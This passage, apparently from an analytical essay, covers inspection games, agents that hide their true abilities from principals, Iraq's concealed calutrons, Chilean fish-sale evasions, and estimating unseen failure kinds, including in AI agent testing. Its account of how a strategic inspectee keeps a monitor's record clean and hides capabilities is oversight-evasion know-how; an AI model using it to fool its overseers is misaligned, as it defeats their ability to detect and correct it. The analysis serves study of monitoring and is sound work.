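If d is 0, the inspectee has no need to limit U, because no inspection can expose it. The committed inspector expects a clean record and gets one, so the game is self-confirming from the first period and the inspector has every reason to consider its policy a success. An honest inspectee would have produced the same reports, so no statistical test on the reports could distinguish the two, however many years they covered.

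An inspector that can't commit has a slightly better chance of noticing something, because it expects some cheating. It calculates that visiting 20% of the time should lead to a detection in 1% of periods. The probability of n clean periods in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches 299. Having no detections after about 300 periods and 60 visits would therefore be surprising at the conventional 5% level. If a period is a week, this takes nearly six years.

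Even then, the inspector has an explanation that doesn't require any new concept, which is that this inspectee happens to be honest. Suppose it gave that a 10% chance at the start and gave its equilibrium calculation the other 90%. After 300 clean periods, the probability of honesty has risen to

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.049) ≈ 0.69.

The inspector has reasoned correctly from an incomplete list of violations, so it trusts an inspectee that has broken the rules 300 times.

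If the inspector acts on its trust and visits in fewer than 4% of periods, K becomes more profitable than U. An inspectee that cares only about the current period will switch to K, and the inspector will eventually catch it. The inspector then returns to its old rate of visits, and the inspectee returns to U. The inspector has learned that the inspectee isn't honest, but it still has no concept of U.

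### An agent that chooses what the principal learns

Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, calculate how much an agent can gain by controlling what the principal discovers. The principal's position is close to that of the unaware inspector. She can't see what the agent does, so she pays according to results. Over many rounds she works out which actions the agent is capable of, and she then writes the contract that earns her the most given those actions. It doesn't occur to her that the agent has been choosing which actions she discovers. For example, a software developer might hide a faster way of working, or a salesperson might sell less than they could so that sales seem to take more effort.

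The principal observes results over time, so the agent can pretend only if it can produce the results of every action on the list. Within that limit, what it can pretend depends on whether the principal can verify what the actions cost.

Suppose first that the principal can't verify the agent's costs. For example, a project might be worth 100 to her and cost the agent 30. The agent behaves as though it could either do nothing or complete the project at a cost of 100. The principal concludes that nobody will do the work for less, so she pays 100, or perhaps 99 if she needs some gain to go ahead. At 100, the agent keeps the entire surplus of 70. Deng and Li prove that an agent with unverifiable costs can always do this, leaving the principal with nothing.

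When the principal can verify costs, the agent must actually bear every cost it claims. It can still leave its cheaper methods off the list and waste effort to make the work look hard. Deng and Li prove that the agent can secure at least 1/e (about 37%) of the greatest possible surplus.

A simple case shows where 1/e comes from. A task succeeds with probability y, and success is worth 1. The agent could achieve any y at no cost, but it shows the principal a cost curve c(y) and wastes enough effort to make the curve true. If she pays it a share α of each success, it picks the y at which the marginal cost c′(y) equals α. To get a particular y, she must therefore pay α = c′(y), which leaves her with (1 − c′(y))y. The agent shapes the curve so that she is left with the same amount R for every y between R and 1:

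c′(y) = 1 − R/y.

She then has nothing to gain from aiming below y = 1, so she pays the agent a share of 1 − R. Adding up the marginal costs from y = R to y = 1 gives a total cost of 1 − R + R ln R. The agent's profit is

(1 − R) − (1 − R + R ln R) = −R ln R,

which is greatest when R = 1/e, and is then also 1/e. The agent and the principal get 37% each, and the agent wastes the remaining 26% keeping up appearances. A principal who knew the truth could have kept everything.

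The principal's share can be much smaller. Deng and Li construct cases in which it is arbitrarily close to zero. They also show that if the agent's most valuable action is worth at most L times as much as the least valuable, not counting doing nothing, the principal gets at least about 0.23/(1 + ln L) of the greatest possible surplus. For L = 10, this is 7%. This bound applies to tasks that either succeed or fail, and to contracts that pay a fixed share of the proceeds. The agent's 1/e holds more generally. The principal never earns more than she would have if she had known all the agent's actions.

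More rounds of observation would not help this principal, because Deng and Li already assume she has finished learning. Verifying costs does help, at least in some cases, because it gives her a fact the agent can't fake for free. An inspector who learns about violations from an inspectee's conduct has the same difficulty, because a patient inspectee decides what conduct the inspector can learn from.

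### Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies compliance with the treaty, visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992) reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the facilities it inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. From 1982, Iraq was working elsewhere on the site to develop a method of enriching uranium, which raises the share of the lighter isotope that bombs require. Its machines, called calutrons, sent a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of light and heavy ions by different amounts.

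Davis and Kay (1992), who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that eight of a planned 70 calutrons were running at a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, when the Gulf War began in 1991. Iraq was also building a copy of the plant further north. At full capacity, Tarmiya could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

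National intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had all overlooked the method. The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them. American analysts considered them slow and inefficient and expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Davis and Kay point out that this judgement ignored decades of progress in electronics. With modern computer controls, Iraqi engineers designed their machines to run more than half the time. Any research laboratory could buy the components, and Iraq ordered the large iron parts from Europe in a rough form that aroused no suspicion. The Los Angeles Times (1991) wrote that the nuclear powers were watching the most advanced routes to a bomb while Iraq took the oldest one, which was also the most fully described in print.

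The IAEA's rules made a clean record likely. They applied to the nuclear material Iraq had declared, not to facilities as such. The agency could demand a special inspection but had never done so, and there is no record of any treaty member asking for one in Iraq. Its directors also had a policy against working with intelligence agencies. Inspectors could have kept visiting the same quarter of Tuwaitha indefinitely without seeing a calutron.

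The evidence that exposed the programme came from outside this routine. Early in the war, a US plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment from it. After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to accept a new kind of inspection, and the first team arrived in May 1991, looking for centrifuges among other things. At Tarmiya, the team noticed an enormous electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets. These did not fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there, but the team could not work out what the plant was for.

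Then a defector described a huge electromagnetic project, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large metal discs that turned out to be calutron magnets. The purpose of the Tarmiya site became much clearer after veterans of the American calutron programme studied the team's pictures of it.

Inspectors tried to reach them at a military site on 23 June, but Iraqi officials kept the team out for three days, and by then the site was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived at another camp without notice. The Iraqis again refused to let them in, but some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Colleagues drove around the camp and photographed the convoy, and Iraqi security men fired on them. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programmes, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

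Iraq's calutrons were not strictly an unconceived violation, because every expert knew the method existed, though most had dismissed it. Gsponer and Hurni, in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, even question whether Western intelligence really failed, since a discovery at the European physics laboratory CERN in 1979 had already shown Iraq's interest in calutrons. But nobody went looking for them, and the experts' knowledge helped only once there was evidence to interpret. If the method had been entirely new, there would have been no veterans to ask about that evidence. As it was, people who knew the method could recognise from photographs of a bombed building what the power supply was for, though Davis and Kay report that some experts still found it hard to believe.

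The new rules, which applied only to Iraq, addressed several of the old weaknesses. Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted in April 1991, gave inspectors the right, at least on paper, to enter any facility in Iraq and stop all movement in and out of it. They planned their visits partly from intelligence supplied by governments. Davis and Kay believe that the visit of 28 June was the first time anyone had attempted a zero-notice inspection anywhere. In August, Resolution 707 ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activities except certain uses of isotopes, and in October, Resolution 715 approved a plan for long-term monitoring.

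Thorne concludes that people concerned with proliferation should not discount any possibility. An inspector can follow this advice by reconsidering methods it has dismissed, which would have been enough in Iraq. It is harder to see how an inspector could follow it for a method that nobody on its side has ever thought of.

### Illegal fish sales in Chile

Inspectees can also invent new violations in response to inspection. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, observed this in a field experiment in September 2015. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Most consumers buy hake from vendors in outdoor markets, and groups of vendors travel together between markets in a fixed weekly rotation. The experiment covered 106 of these groups. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of them to visits from government inspectors, who could confiscate the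 fish and fine a vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. They also varied whether the visits followed a predictable schedule and whether a group received one visit a week or several. Separately, they randomised a campaign that told consumers about the ban.

To find out what the vendors were really doing, the researchers sent 29 people to pose as shoppers and try to buy hake. These mystery shoppers didn't know which markets were being inspected, and the inspectors didn't know about the study.

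The shoppers found two common evasions. Some vendors kept the hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed that they had frozen it in August, before the ban. The rules prohibited frozen hake too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. The researchers had not anticipated the second evasion and could collect systematic data on it only because the shoppers reported it early in the month.

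The table shows the estimated effect of inspections on the share of stalls selling hake, compared with markets without the treatment. The first two rows are for markets that had inspections but no consumer campaign. The other rows combine markets with and without the campaign.

| Type of inspection | Hake counted | Effect, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fresh and on display | −17.8 | 8.2 |
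| All | Any, including hidden and "frozen" | −13.0 | 8.9 |
| Predictable schedule | Any | −6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable schedule | Any | −19.2 | 9.4 |
| More frequent visits | Any | −7.0 | 9.5 |
| Less frequent visits | Any | −16.2 | 9.0 |

Before the programme, about 43% of vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake, so a drop of 17.8 points in open sales is large. But the effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant once hidden and "frozen" fish are included. An official who counted only the hake on display would have overestimated how much the inspections achieved.

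The evasions spread as inspections continued. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it. After a fourth visit, virtually all of them were. After the programme began, no vendors hid or froze hake in markets far from any inspections, but about 4% did in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one. Vendors also learned where and when the inspectors went, and sold more at the markets and on the weekdays that the inspectors skipped.

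Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the pattern with a model in which each visit teaches the vendor something about the inspectors' weaknesses. Let θ be the probability of a visit and g(Y) the probability that an evasion works for a vendor who has experienced Y visits. The chance of a fine for a vendor who uses the evasion is then

θ(1 − g(Y)),

and g(Y) rises with every visit. In one of their simulations θ is 0.5 and g starts near zero and approaches 0.7, so the risk of a fine falls from about 50% to about 15% while the inspector works as hard as ever. More frequent visits make vendors more wary, but also teach them faster. In the experiment, frequent visits seemed to work less well, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The model also implies that frequent visits do better in the long run, once vendors have little left to learn. The advantage of unpredictable over predictable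 visits is better established (p = 0.036).

Repetition was less favourable to the Chilean inspectors than it is in Schipper's discovery process, where the moves exist from the start and each round can only add to what the players know about them. The Chilean vendors were still developing their methods. They could also see when an inspector overlooked a cooler, while the inspector learned nothing from the visit. The researchers learned of the new methods because they had a second set of observers, whom the vendors didn't know about and so didn't try to fool.

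The consumer campaign reduced sales of hake in any form by about 13 points, roughly as much as the inspections did, and vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze fish. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found the campaign almost as cost-effective as the inspections, and the Chilean government later expanded it. The campaign worked by reducing demand, which makes every way of selling hake less profitable, whether or not an inspector has thought of it. It did not eliminate the gain from selling, however, and some vendors continued.

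## What an inspector can do who suspects that something is missing

An inspector who has been surprised once has some reason to expect another surprise. The researchers in Chile did not anticipate the "frozen" hake, and once their shoppers had reported it, they could reasonably wonder what else the vendors were doing. Believing that one may be missing something, without knowing what, is called awareness of unawareness.

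Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, show that a player can't deduce that she is overlooking something, but she can come to believe it by induction. In their model, a player believes a statement if it is true in every course of play she considers possible. She can describe only the courses of play she is aware of, and she finds nothing missing from those. But she remembers discovering things she had never considered, so she can expect to discover more. She can also see that other people overlook possibilities, and she has no reason to think herself the exception.

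Grant and Quiggin count a statement as supported by past experience if a person believes that it was once true and doesn't believe that it was ever false. "There are possibilities I am unaware of" passes this test easily. A person who discovers a possibility they had missed learns that the statement was once true, and no experience can show them that it was ever false, because nobody can observe that their own list of possibilities is complete.

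The inspector's suspicion is useful only if it varies between situations. In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) let a decision-maker distinguish actions that she understands well through past experience from actions that may still bring surprises. An inspector could likewise trust its list of possible violations for a type of plant that it has visited for decades and doubt it for a new type. Trusting the list is risky against a patient inspectee, which may be holding back a violation that the inspector has not thought of.

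### Putting "something" into the model

Halpern and Rêgo represent the suspicion by adding a "virtual move" to a player's picture of the game. The inspector's picture would then contain complying, K and a third move with no description. The inspector can't work out what would happen after this move, so it guesses the payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to the way a chess program explores possible moves to a certain depth and then scores the position it reaches.

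The inspector may be wrong about whether the inspectee has such a move and about what it would lead to. Even so, Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalized Nash equilibrium. The suspicion can still change what people do. A country that thinks its enemy may have a weapon it cannot conceive of might make peace overtures, and a person who expects to discover more options might put off a decision.

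Schipper uses placeholder actions, labelled "something" and "another thing", to show how suspicion can lead to discovery. In the example, two partners always receive the same payoff. One can stop at once, which gives each of them 4, or continue. If she continues, she can choose a safe option, which yields 3 as far as she knows, or a risky one, which yields 5 or 0 depending on what her partner does. The safe option also lets her partner make a move she has never conceived of.

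Without any suspicion, she would never continue just to play safe, because that would give her a payoff of 3 when she could get 4, so she never discovers the move. If she suspects "something" and guesses that its payoff is high enough, continuing and playing safe becomes her only rationalizable choice, and she discovers what her partner can do. If her guess is too low, she doesn't look, and she could stay vaguely suspicious forever. Schipper offers no theory of where the guess comes from.

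Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, show how a person's choices could reveal such guesses. They add "none of the above" to the outcomes the person can describe. Suppose she has two possible actions and can describe two outcomes. A description of the situation specifies the outcome of each action, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 descriptions. Adding "none of the above" gives 3 × 3 = 9, and the five that include it are incomplete.

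The inspector can bet that the outcome will be something not on her list, even though she can't sensibly bet on a particular outcome she has never conceived of. Once the outcome is known, everyone can check whether it was on the list, so they can settle the bet. The odds she accepts show how likely she thinks an unlisted outcome is.

Her other choices reveal how much she would like or dislike one. Karni and Vierø give the example of a captain who can sail from Spain to India around Africa or try an unknown route west. To put illustrative numbers on it, let safe arrival be worth 100 and sinking 0. The African route has an 80% chance of safe arrival and is therefore worth 80. The captain gives the western route a 50% chance of safe arrival, a 30% chance of sinking and a 20% chance of something else entirely. If the unknown outcome is worth u, the captain should sail west only if

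0.5 × 100 + 0.2u > 80, that is, u > 150.

A captain who sails west must therefore find the unknown more attractive than India. Karni and Vierø describe a high u as excitement and a low one as fear. An inspector has good reason to fear the unknown, since it suspects a violation. But u represents the captain's attitude and is no evidence of what lies to the west. Likewise, an inspector's fear is no evidence of how much the inspectee could gain.

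A discovery can make what is still unknown seem smaller or larger. Explorers who found a new region left fewer regions to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions. Karni and Vierø allow for both reactions. An inspector who finds an old trick on a site may reasonably think that fewer remain, but one who catches the inspectee inventing tricks as the Chilean vendors did should probably expect more.

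### What a discovery does to old beliefs

After a discovery, the inspector has to fit the new possibility in among the old ones. Karni and Vierø had proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. It requires the old possibilities to keep their relative odds. If π₀ and π₁ are the person's probabilities before and after the discovery, then

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

for any two events E and F that the person could already describe. Francetich and Schipper use the rule for a buyer who may become aware of more types of contractor.

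The inspector that has seen 300 periods without a detection gives a 69% chance to the inspectee being honest and a 31% chance to it committing K now and then. The inspector now conceives of U and thinks there is a 40% chance that the inspectee has been using it. Reverse Bayesianism splits the remaining 60% in the old proportions, giving 41% to honesty and 19% to occasional use of K. It is called "reverse" because ordinary Bayesian updating would undo this step if the inspector later ruled out U, returning the two figures to 69% and 31%. The rule does not specify how to arrive at the 40%.

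One objection to reverse Bayesianism is that becoming aware of something often provides information about other things. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) therefore splits the change in beliefs into two steps. The person first extends her beliefs to the new possibilities, keeping the old odds, and then updates as usual on what the discovery taught her. The overall change satisfies reverse Bayesianism only if the second step rules nothing out. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) similarly notes that a disclosure may both inform people and expand their awareness.

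In the inspection example, keeping the old odds would be a serious mistake. The inspector trusts the inspectee only because of the 300 clean periods, and a dishonest inspectee that knew about U would have left the same record. The inspector should therefore return to its initial 10% chance of honesty rather than use the 41% it gets from reverse Bayesianism.

Experiments suggest that people can make this kind of revision, though not immediately. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic deviation from reverse Bayesianism when the world after an unforeseen event still contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a very different one. An earlier version of the paper, *Reverse Bayesianism*, reports two pre-registered experiments in which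 participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. If inspectors are similar, an inspectorate can't count on its staff to become suspicious unprompted, and would do better to instruct them to search for the unexpected.

### Targeted checks and broad search

An inspector who suspects that the list of violations is incomplete has to divide visits between targeted checks, which look for a violation on the list, and broad searches, which have no listed target. In a broad search, the inspector might spend the day in a randomly chosen part of the site and ask the staff to account for whatever is there.

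To continue the example with U, suppose that checks for K never expose U (d = 0), and that a broad search exposes any violation, K or U, with probability b = 0.25. The inspector commits to a broad search in a share s of periods and a targeted check for K in a share t. Deterrence then requires

0.25s ≥ 1/6 for U, and

0.25s + t ≥ 0.2 for K.

The inspector therefore needs to make a broad search in two thirds of periods to deter U. Across all periods, these searches give a 1/6 chance of catching K, so the inspector needs targeted checks for K in only another 0.2 − 1/6 = 1/30 of periods. In total, the inspector visits in 70% of periods. It would need to visit in 20% if K were the only violation, and in 37% if it knew about U and could check for it directly.

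If b is below 1/6, no amount of broad search will deter U. An inspector that can make only one visit per period needs a slightly higher b, about 0.172, because it must use some visits to check for K. Using 0.25 for every violation is also generous, since the inspectee can pick the one that a broad search is least likely to expose.

At a cost of 1 per visit, the inspector loses 0.7 per period. An inspector that checks only for K loses 0.2 per period if there is nothing else to find, and 20.2 if the inspectee has U. Let p be the probability that it has U. Broad search is worthwhile if

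0.7 < 0.2 + 20p, that is, p > 2.5%.

So even a mild suspicion can justify a lot of searching when a missed violation is this harmful. But the inspector can't get p from its own list, so it has to estimate from other evidence how much it hasn't seen.

If broad searches deter the inspectee from ever using U, the inspector never discovers U. The record then looks the same as it would if there were nothing to deter, so anyone who wants to cut the budget can point to years of searches that found nothing. The inspector also can't replace the broad searches with cheaper checks for U, because it still doesn't know what U is.

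### How much depends on the guess

The calculation above uses the true gain from U, 8, which the inspector doesn't know. The inspector has only a virtual move with a guessed gain, h. If the penalty of 40 applies to anything the inspector finds, the deterrence threshold for the virtual move is h/(h + 40). With b = 0.25, the inspector must search broadly in a fraction 4h/(h + 40) of periods.

| Guessed gain, h | Detection probability needed | Periods with broad search | Periods with a targeted check for K |
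|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 36% | 11% |
| 8 | 17% | 67% | 3% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 13.3 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 33% | no rate is enough | – |

An inspector that guesses 4 will deter K but not U, because the inspectee still expects to gain 8 − 48 × 0.09, or about 3.6, each time it uses U. If the inspectee uses U in every period, the inspector will catch it after 11 periods on average and can then correct its guess. A guess that is too high produces no such evidence. The inspector that guesses 13.3 searches in every period, finds nothing and can't tell that two thirds of the searches would have been enough.

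An inspector that distrusts its guesses might plan for the worst case instead. But if the gain has no upper limit, the detection probability needed approaches 1, and no search with b below 1 can provide that. Planning for the worst case requires a limit G on what the inspectee could gain. With a broad search in every period, the inspector can deter a gain of G if the penalty is at least

G(1 − b)/b = 3G.

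In the earlier example, the patient inspectee waited for a gain of 200. For that gain, the penalty would have to be 600, 15 times the current one. An inspector that cannot put a limit on G, or cannot impose such a penalty, has no inspection policy that covers the worst case and may conclude that it should refuse the agreement.

### The argument for precaution

The precautionary principle, used mostly in environmental policy, is a rule for this kind of situation. A widely cited version from 1998 calls for precautions against threats of harm even when science has not fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity that might cause the harm.

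Grant and Quiggin defend the principle as a rule of thumb for people who know they haven't thought of every possibility. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only known risks will make poorly understood options look better than they are. A cautious rule can offset this bias.

In their example, a decision-maker must approve or reject a project. In this version, which uses illustrative numbers, the project brings a benefit of 10 and has a 50% chance of causing damage. She thinks any damage would cost 4, so she expects a net gain of 8. But in 30% of such projects the damage would cost 100, a possibility she hasn't conceived of. She can pay 1 for a study that would reveal which kind of project this is.

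| Policy | What she expects | True average result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −6.4 |
| Study first, and approve unless it reveals a severe hazard | 7 | 4.6 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |

By the decision-maker's own calculation, the study and any other precaution are a waste of money. Grant and Quiggin therefore evaluate a rule from the viewpoint of someone who can see the whole situation, such as a better-informed adviser or the decision-maker herself later on.

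Grant and Quiggin compare two versions of the principle. When some option is free of surprises, the strong form rules out every option that could bring an unpleasant surprise. Here she must reject the project, and she can't even commission the study, because the study could leave her with a loss of 1. The modified form allows an option that is open to surprises if she has a fallback that limits the loss to less than she would expect to gain without a surprise. She can then study the project first and drop it if she finds a severe hazard. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better than the strong form whenever an unpleasant surprise is less likely than not.

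Critics of the precautionary principle, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that every course of action carries some risk, so a strong version of it would forbid every option, including doing nothing. The objection also applies to inspection, because any agreement might have a loophole that nobody has thought of. If that were reason enough to refuse, no government could sign an arms control treaty or license a chemical plant.

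Grant and Quiggin reply that the principle makes sense only when one option is free of surprises. Refusing an agreement may bring surprises too. Without a test ban, for example, a rival can develop new weapons openly, and some of those may be unexpected.

People can disagree about which option is safe. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the safe option in climate policy is to stabilise the climate, because economists understand the cost of cutting emissions fairly well, at roughly 3% of GDP, while continued warming could bring severe surprises. Someone who expected the surprises to come from the economy would reach the opposite conclusion from the same principle.

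The modified form is more promising for inspection. Quiggin mentions pilot projects as a possible fallback, and the equivalent here might be a trial period after which the inspector's side can withdraw. But a fallback helps only if the surprise shows up before most of the damage is done. In Grant and Quiggin's example, the study always reveals a severe hazard, and no one is trying to hide it. Suppose instead an inspector makes a broad search in each of 10 trial periods, with b = 0.25. An inspectee that used U throughout would have only a 6% chance of escaping detection, but one that waited until the trial was over would be certain to pass.

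A more reliable fallback is to limit what the inspectee could gain at any one time, for instance by restricting the amount of material on the site. In the example, an inspector that searches in every period can deter any violation with a gain of up to 13.3 without knowing what the violation is, provided the limit on the gain holds and b is 0.25 for that violation too.

Grant and Quiggin also consider who should pay for the study when one party proposes a project and a regulator decides whether to approve it. If neither suspects a hidden hazard, the proponent skips the study and the regulator approves the project. The result is the same if only the proponent is suspicious, because a study costs money and could only lead to rejection. If the regulator is suspicious and refuses to approve anything without a study, the proponent has a reason to pay for one, as long as the project is profitable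 enough. The regulator does not have to name a hazard to require the study.

An inspector could similarly require the inspectee to show that its operations contain no surprises. In Grant and Quiggin's model, the proponent decides only whether to commission the study and cannot influence its findings, but an inspectee that wanted to keep U secret could pay for a thorough study of everything else.

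## Estimating how many kinds of violation remain unseen

In the example with U, broad search was worthwhile if the chance of a hidden violation was above 2.5%, but the inspector couldn't work out that chance from its own list. For a similar problem, statisticians use the rarest items in a record to estimate how much the record is missing. This works well when the record is a fair sample, but an inspectee that chooses its violations carefully can make the estimate badly wrong.

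### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose an inspectorate has recorded n breaches and sorted them into kinds, and f₁ of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next recorded breach will be of a new kind as f₁/n. With 200 breaches and 12 kinds seen once, this is 12/200, or 6%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. It came out of his work with Alan Turing on Allied code-breaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts.

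To see why, remove one breach from the record and check whether the other 199 include another of its kind. If they don't, this breach would have surprised an inspector who knew only those 199. Repeating this for every breach gives 12 surprises in 200 trials, one for each kind that appeared only once.

The algebra is short. Let pᵢ be the probability that a breach is of kind i. The chance that kind i is missing from n breaches and then turns up in the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected chance of a new kind is

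Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

In n + 1 breaches, kind i appears exactly once with probability (n + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n + 1 gives Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, the probability that the last breach is of a kind not seen in the first n. *Forking* (2026) applies this identity to text. The inspector has only n breaches, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the estimate to software developers because it errs on the side of caution. In the paper's simulation of 50 reports about 20 equally common bugs, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure averaged 7.7%. However, the estimate was below the true figure in 43% of the simulated samples.

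The 6% is a share of future breaches, not a number of kinds. It could come from 60 unseen kinds that each make up 0.1% of breaches, or from 600 that each make up 0.01%. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species with the Chao1 formula, which for a large sample is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 6, the inspectorate should expect at least 12 more kinds. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that such counts are useful for computer security, because the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities may be unlimited in practice. This objection applies less to the Good–Turing estimate, because even an unlimited number of kinds can have a small combined probability.

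### How far off it can be

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N independent observations differs from the true chance of a new kind by no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 200 breaches and 95% confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, so the inspectorate can conclude only that the true figure is below about 42%. It would need 20,000 breaches to reduce the margin to 3.6 points. Typical errors are much smaller than these margins. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the average squared error, for the least favourable mix of kinds, between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 200 breaches, that means an error of about 5.5 points, still almost as large as the estimate itself.

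Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can achieve a small relative error in the unseen share for every possible mix of kinds, even with unlimited data. This matters if a breach is so harmful that the inspector needs to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

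These results assume that the observations are independent and come from a mix of kinds that stays the same. The estimate also depends on how finely the inspector sorts observations into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted the same data from wearable sensors into 14, 44 and then 78 states, and the share of situations with too little data rose each time. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the finest sorting made nearly every item its own kind, and the estimate stayed near 100%. An unaware inspector is more likely to sort too coarsely. If it files a new trick under an old heading, the trick never counts as a kind seen once.

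### Software tests that find no fault

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) used the estimate to interpret software tests that found nothing wrong. The tests were fuzzing campaigns, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program millions of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. With no crashes to count, Böhme counted the paths that inputs took through the code. An input that caused a new kind of crash would also take a new path, so the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new kind of crash.

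One campaign tested libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated risk was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and no crashes. Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates had fairly little bias and became more accurate as the campaigns went on. However, the estimates covered only inputs that the fuzzer could generate, so a fault that only other inputs can trigger has no effect on the count.

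Later work found that the estimate can be too high or too low. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and build further inputs from them, so their chance of finding a given fault rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the standard estimators then greatly underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

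Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, studied the opposite error in fuzzers that don't adapt. A single input can reach hundreds of pieces of code for the first time, and the Good–Turing estimate counts each piece separately. They instead counted the inputs that had reached at least one piece of code no other input had reached. In 24-hour campaigns on eight programs, with 20 repetitions each, this made the median error about a fifth as large. For fuzzers that do adapt, they also tested an estimator that uses only the data since the fuzzer last saved an input. Its estimates of the chance of reaching new code were, on average, at least 100 times too low for every program. These tests involved no deliberate deception, and the programs did not change in response to them.

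### Failures of language models

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to AI agents. A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. They therefore constructed an upper limit that has a 95% probability of holding throughout testing.

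The limit works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below u. The bettor gains a little after each session that reveals no new kind of failure and loses much more after one that does. Once the bettor has 20 times the original stake, the developer can rule out a chance of u or more.

Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified 538 kinds of failure. They ran 1,000 simulated tests by drawing sessions at random. The chance of a new kind of failure started at around 15%, and certifying that it had dropped below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. Their method requires test sessions to resemble later use, or to differ from it in a known way that the developer can correct for. If the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, they write, the problem would be "hopeless",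 because the developer could learn nothing about later sessions from earlier ones.

Other studies show how a catalogue of failures can look complete. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 kinds. A random sample of 50 runs contained 81% of these kinds on average, and a sample of 2,000 contained 99%. But these percentages are based only on the kinds found in the 3,211 runs, so they can't reflect a kind missing from all of them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed one AI agent system in everyday use for eight weeks. Thousands of tests and hundreds of checks stopped 87% of known incidents from recurring but prevented no new ones. The best detector was a person reading the system's output, which is a form of broad search.

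### What a strategic inspectee does to the estimate

An inspector's record contains only the violations it detected. Let p_v now be the share of all violations that are of kind v, and x_v the probability that the inspector detects one. The share of kind v in the record is then

q_v = p_v x_v / Σ p_w x_w,

where the sum runs over all kinds w. The Good–Turing method estimates how much of q is still unseen, but the inspector needs to know how much of p is. If x_v is 0, q_v is 0 too, however common the violation is. The inspector could collect records forever and the estimate would still leave it out.

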